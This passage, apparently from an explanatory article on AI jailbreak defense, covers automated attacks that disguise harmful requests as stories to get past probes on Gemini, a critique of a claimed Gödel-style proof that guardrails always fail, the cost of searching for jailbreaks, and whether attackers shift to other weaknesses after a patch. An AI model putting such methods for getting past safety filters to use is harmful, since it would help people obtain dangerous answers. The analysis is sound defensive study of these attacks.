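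For the last row of the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story. Rewriting can make a request harmless, so the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the answer was at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. They had first let the attacking model try ten times and learn from each failure, but this worked slightly worse than ten independent first attempts, so feedback was of little use to this attacker. An automated search for better instructions raised the attacker's success rate on a single try from 20% to 26%.

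Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their findings still helped Google add probes to the public versions of Gemini, where the gain on long prompts is valuable even if skilled attackers can get through.

### The argument that no finite set of guardrails is enough

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it, so repairs might never end. He bases this on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

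The proof treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. It also assumes at first that prompts can be of any length. The set of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt produces another one. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, Vassilev considers the statement

T: every program that outputs x is longer than n.

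There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, so T must be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of T for one of them. A program could then search all prompts and proofs until it found that one, and output x. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it is shorter than n. Its output of x would then contradict T. So for large n, the checker can't verify T for any of the prompts where it is true.

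This shows that the checker can't prove certain facts about the length of programs. It doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will get past any policy, because a filter can block a prompt without determining anything about the shortest program that outputs it. The theorem applies even to a finite guardrail that blocks every message, which no prompt can defeat. The argument would also need the premise that the filter has to let useful requests through, and a proof that no finite set of rules can separate those from harmful ones. Both are plausible, but the paper doesn't supply them. There seems to be no published reply to the proof.

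Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a provider could in principle list all the forbidden ones. But he points out that there are too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all. This is a better practical reason to expect gaps than the theorem itself.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) does require the filter to accept ordinary prompts. Its main theorem concerns filters that run much faster than the model they protect, and it assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that take a certain amount of computation to open. If they exist, there is a model for which someone can generate harmful prompts that no much faster filter can tell from innocent ones, roughly because the model has time to open the puzzle and the filter doesn't.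 This is a reason for caution about first-stage filters that use little compute. However, the theorem proves only that such a model can exist, not that any commercial model is one, and it doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model.

### The cost of finding the next jailbreak

Even if a successful prompt always exists, it may be too expensive to find. If one prompt in a trillion worked and each try cost a tenth of a cent, a random search would cost about a billion dollars on average. But real attackers don't search at random, and AISI's automated search needed only about 660,000 queries to defeat Anthropic's classifiers. Neither figure follows from Vassilev's theorem, which doesn't cover cost. He notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a working prompt, and that each update can disable prompts that worked against the old rules.

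His practical aim, according to NIST, is therefore to reach a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible whether or not the proof is correct.

Deterring people from searching for jailbreaks is harder when attackers share what they find. In 2023, one person's search could serve hundreds of people who copied the prompt. Vassilev observes that when a weakness is found in one company's system, attackers usually soon exploit it in other companies' systems that have it. A search therefore has to take more effort than the jailbreak is worth to everyone who will use it before the repair. Fast repairs reduce that value, even if they don't make the next search harder.

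Attackers also have very different resources, so a cost that deters a hobbyist may be trivial for a government, and Vassilev doesn't suggest a figure. Results from Anthropic's bounties suggest that redesigning a filter can raise the cost of finding a jailbreak, but the bounties turned up too few jailbreaks to show by how much.

### Whether attackers move to another gap

People often assume that attackers respond to a repair by moving to the next weakest point. If they all did so without difficulty, a repair would reduce the share of attacks missed only by the difference between the miss rates at the old weakest point and the new one. In Kramár and colleagues' results, replacing the attention probe with the selected one cuts the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to 3.0%. For an attacker who switched from long prompts to disguised ones, the rate of getting past the probe would fall only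 from 87.9% to 42.5%, which is still a substantial improvement but much smaller than the result for long prompts suggests.

This calculation shows what attackers could gain by moving, not whether they move. To measure that, a provider would have to follow the people who used a jailbreak before the repair and count their successes on every other route afterwards. The share displaced would be

(additional successes elsewhere) / (successes that the repair prevented).

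If a patch prevented 100 successful jailbreaks but the same users achieved 40 more by other methods, 40% of the prevented jailbreaks would have been replaced and the net reduction would be 60. Measuring this replacement requires a comparison group, because users also change techniques for other reasons. A provider could apply the patch to a random half of accounts and compare the two halves, but it could justify leaving a known jailbreak open only for subjects where little harm was at stake. Even then, users who opened new accounts or moved to another provider would appear to have given up.

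None of the studies discussed here measured how a repair changes what attackers do. Peng and colleagues chose their altered attacks before the test, Yang and colleagues presented ten known kinds of jailbreak in a fixed order, and Kramár and colleagues didn't observe attackers before and after a repair. After OpenAI's update of November 2023, researchers, rather than attackers, made many old prompts work again by slightly changing the wording. In Anthropic's bounties, the successful techniques changed as the classifiers did, but the participants and rewards also changed. The threat reports describe a few people who switched models after refusals or bans, but don't show how many others stopped.

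How well a repair works probably depends on the user. It may stop many people who copy prompts, at least until someone posts a new one, but have little effect on persistent posters like the small core in the 2023 forum data. Anthropic could at least use its 30-day records of Fable use to check how many accounts that used a jailbreak obtained another forbidden answer in the weeks after the repair.
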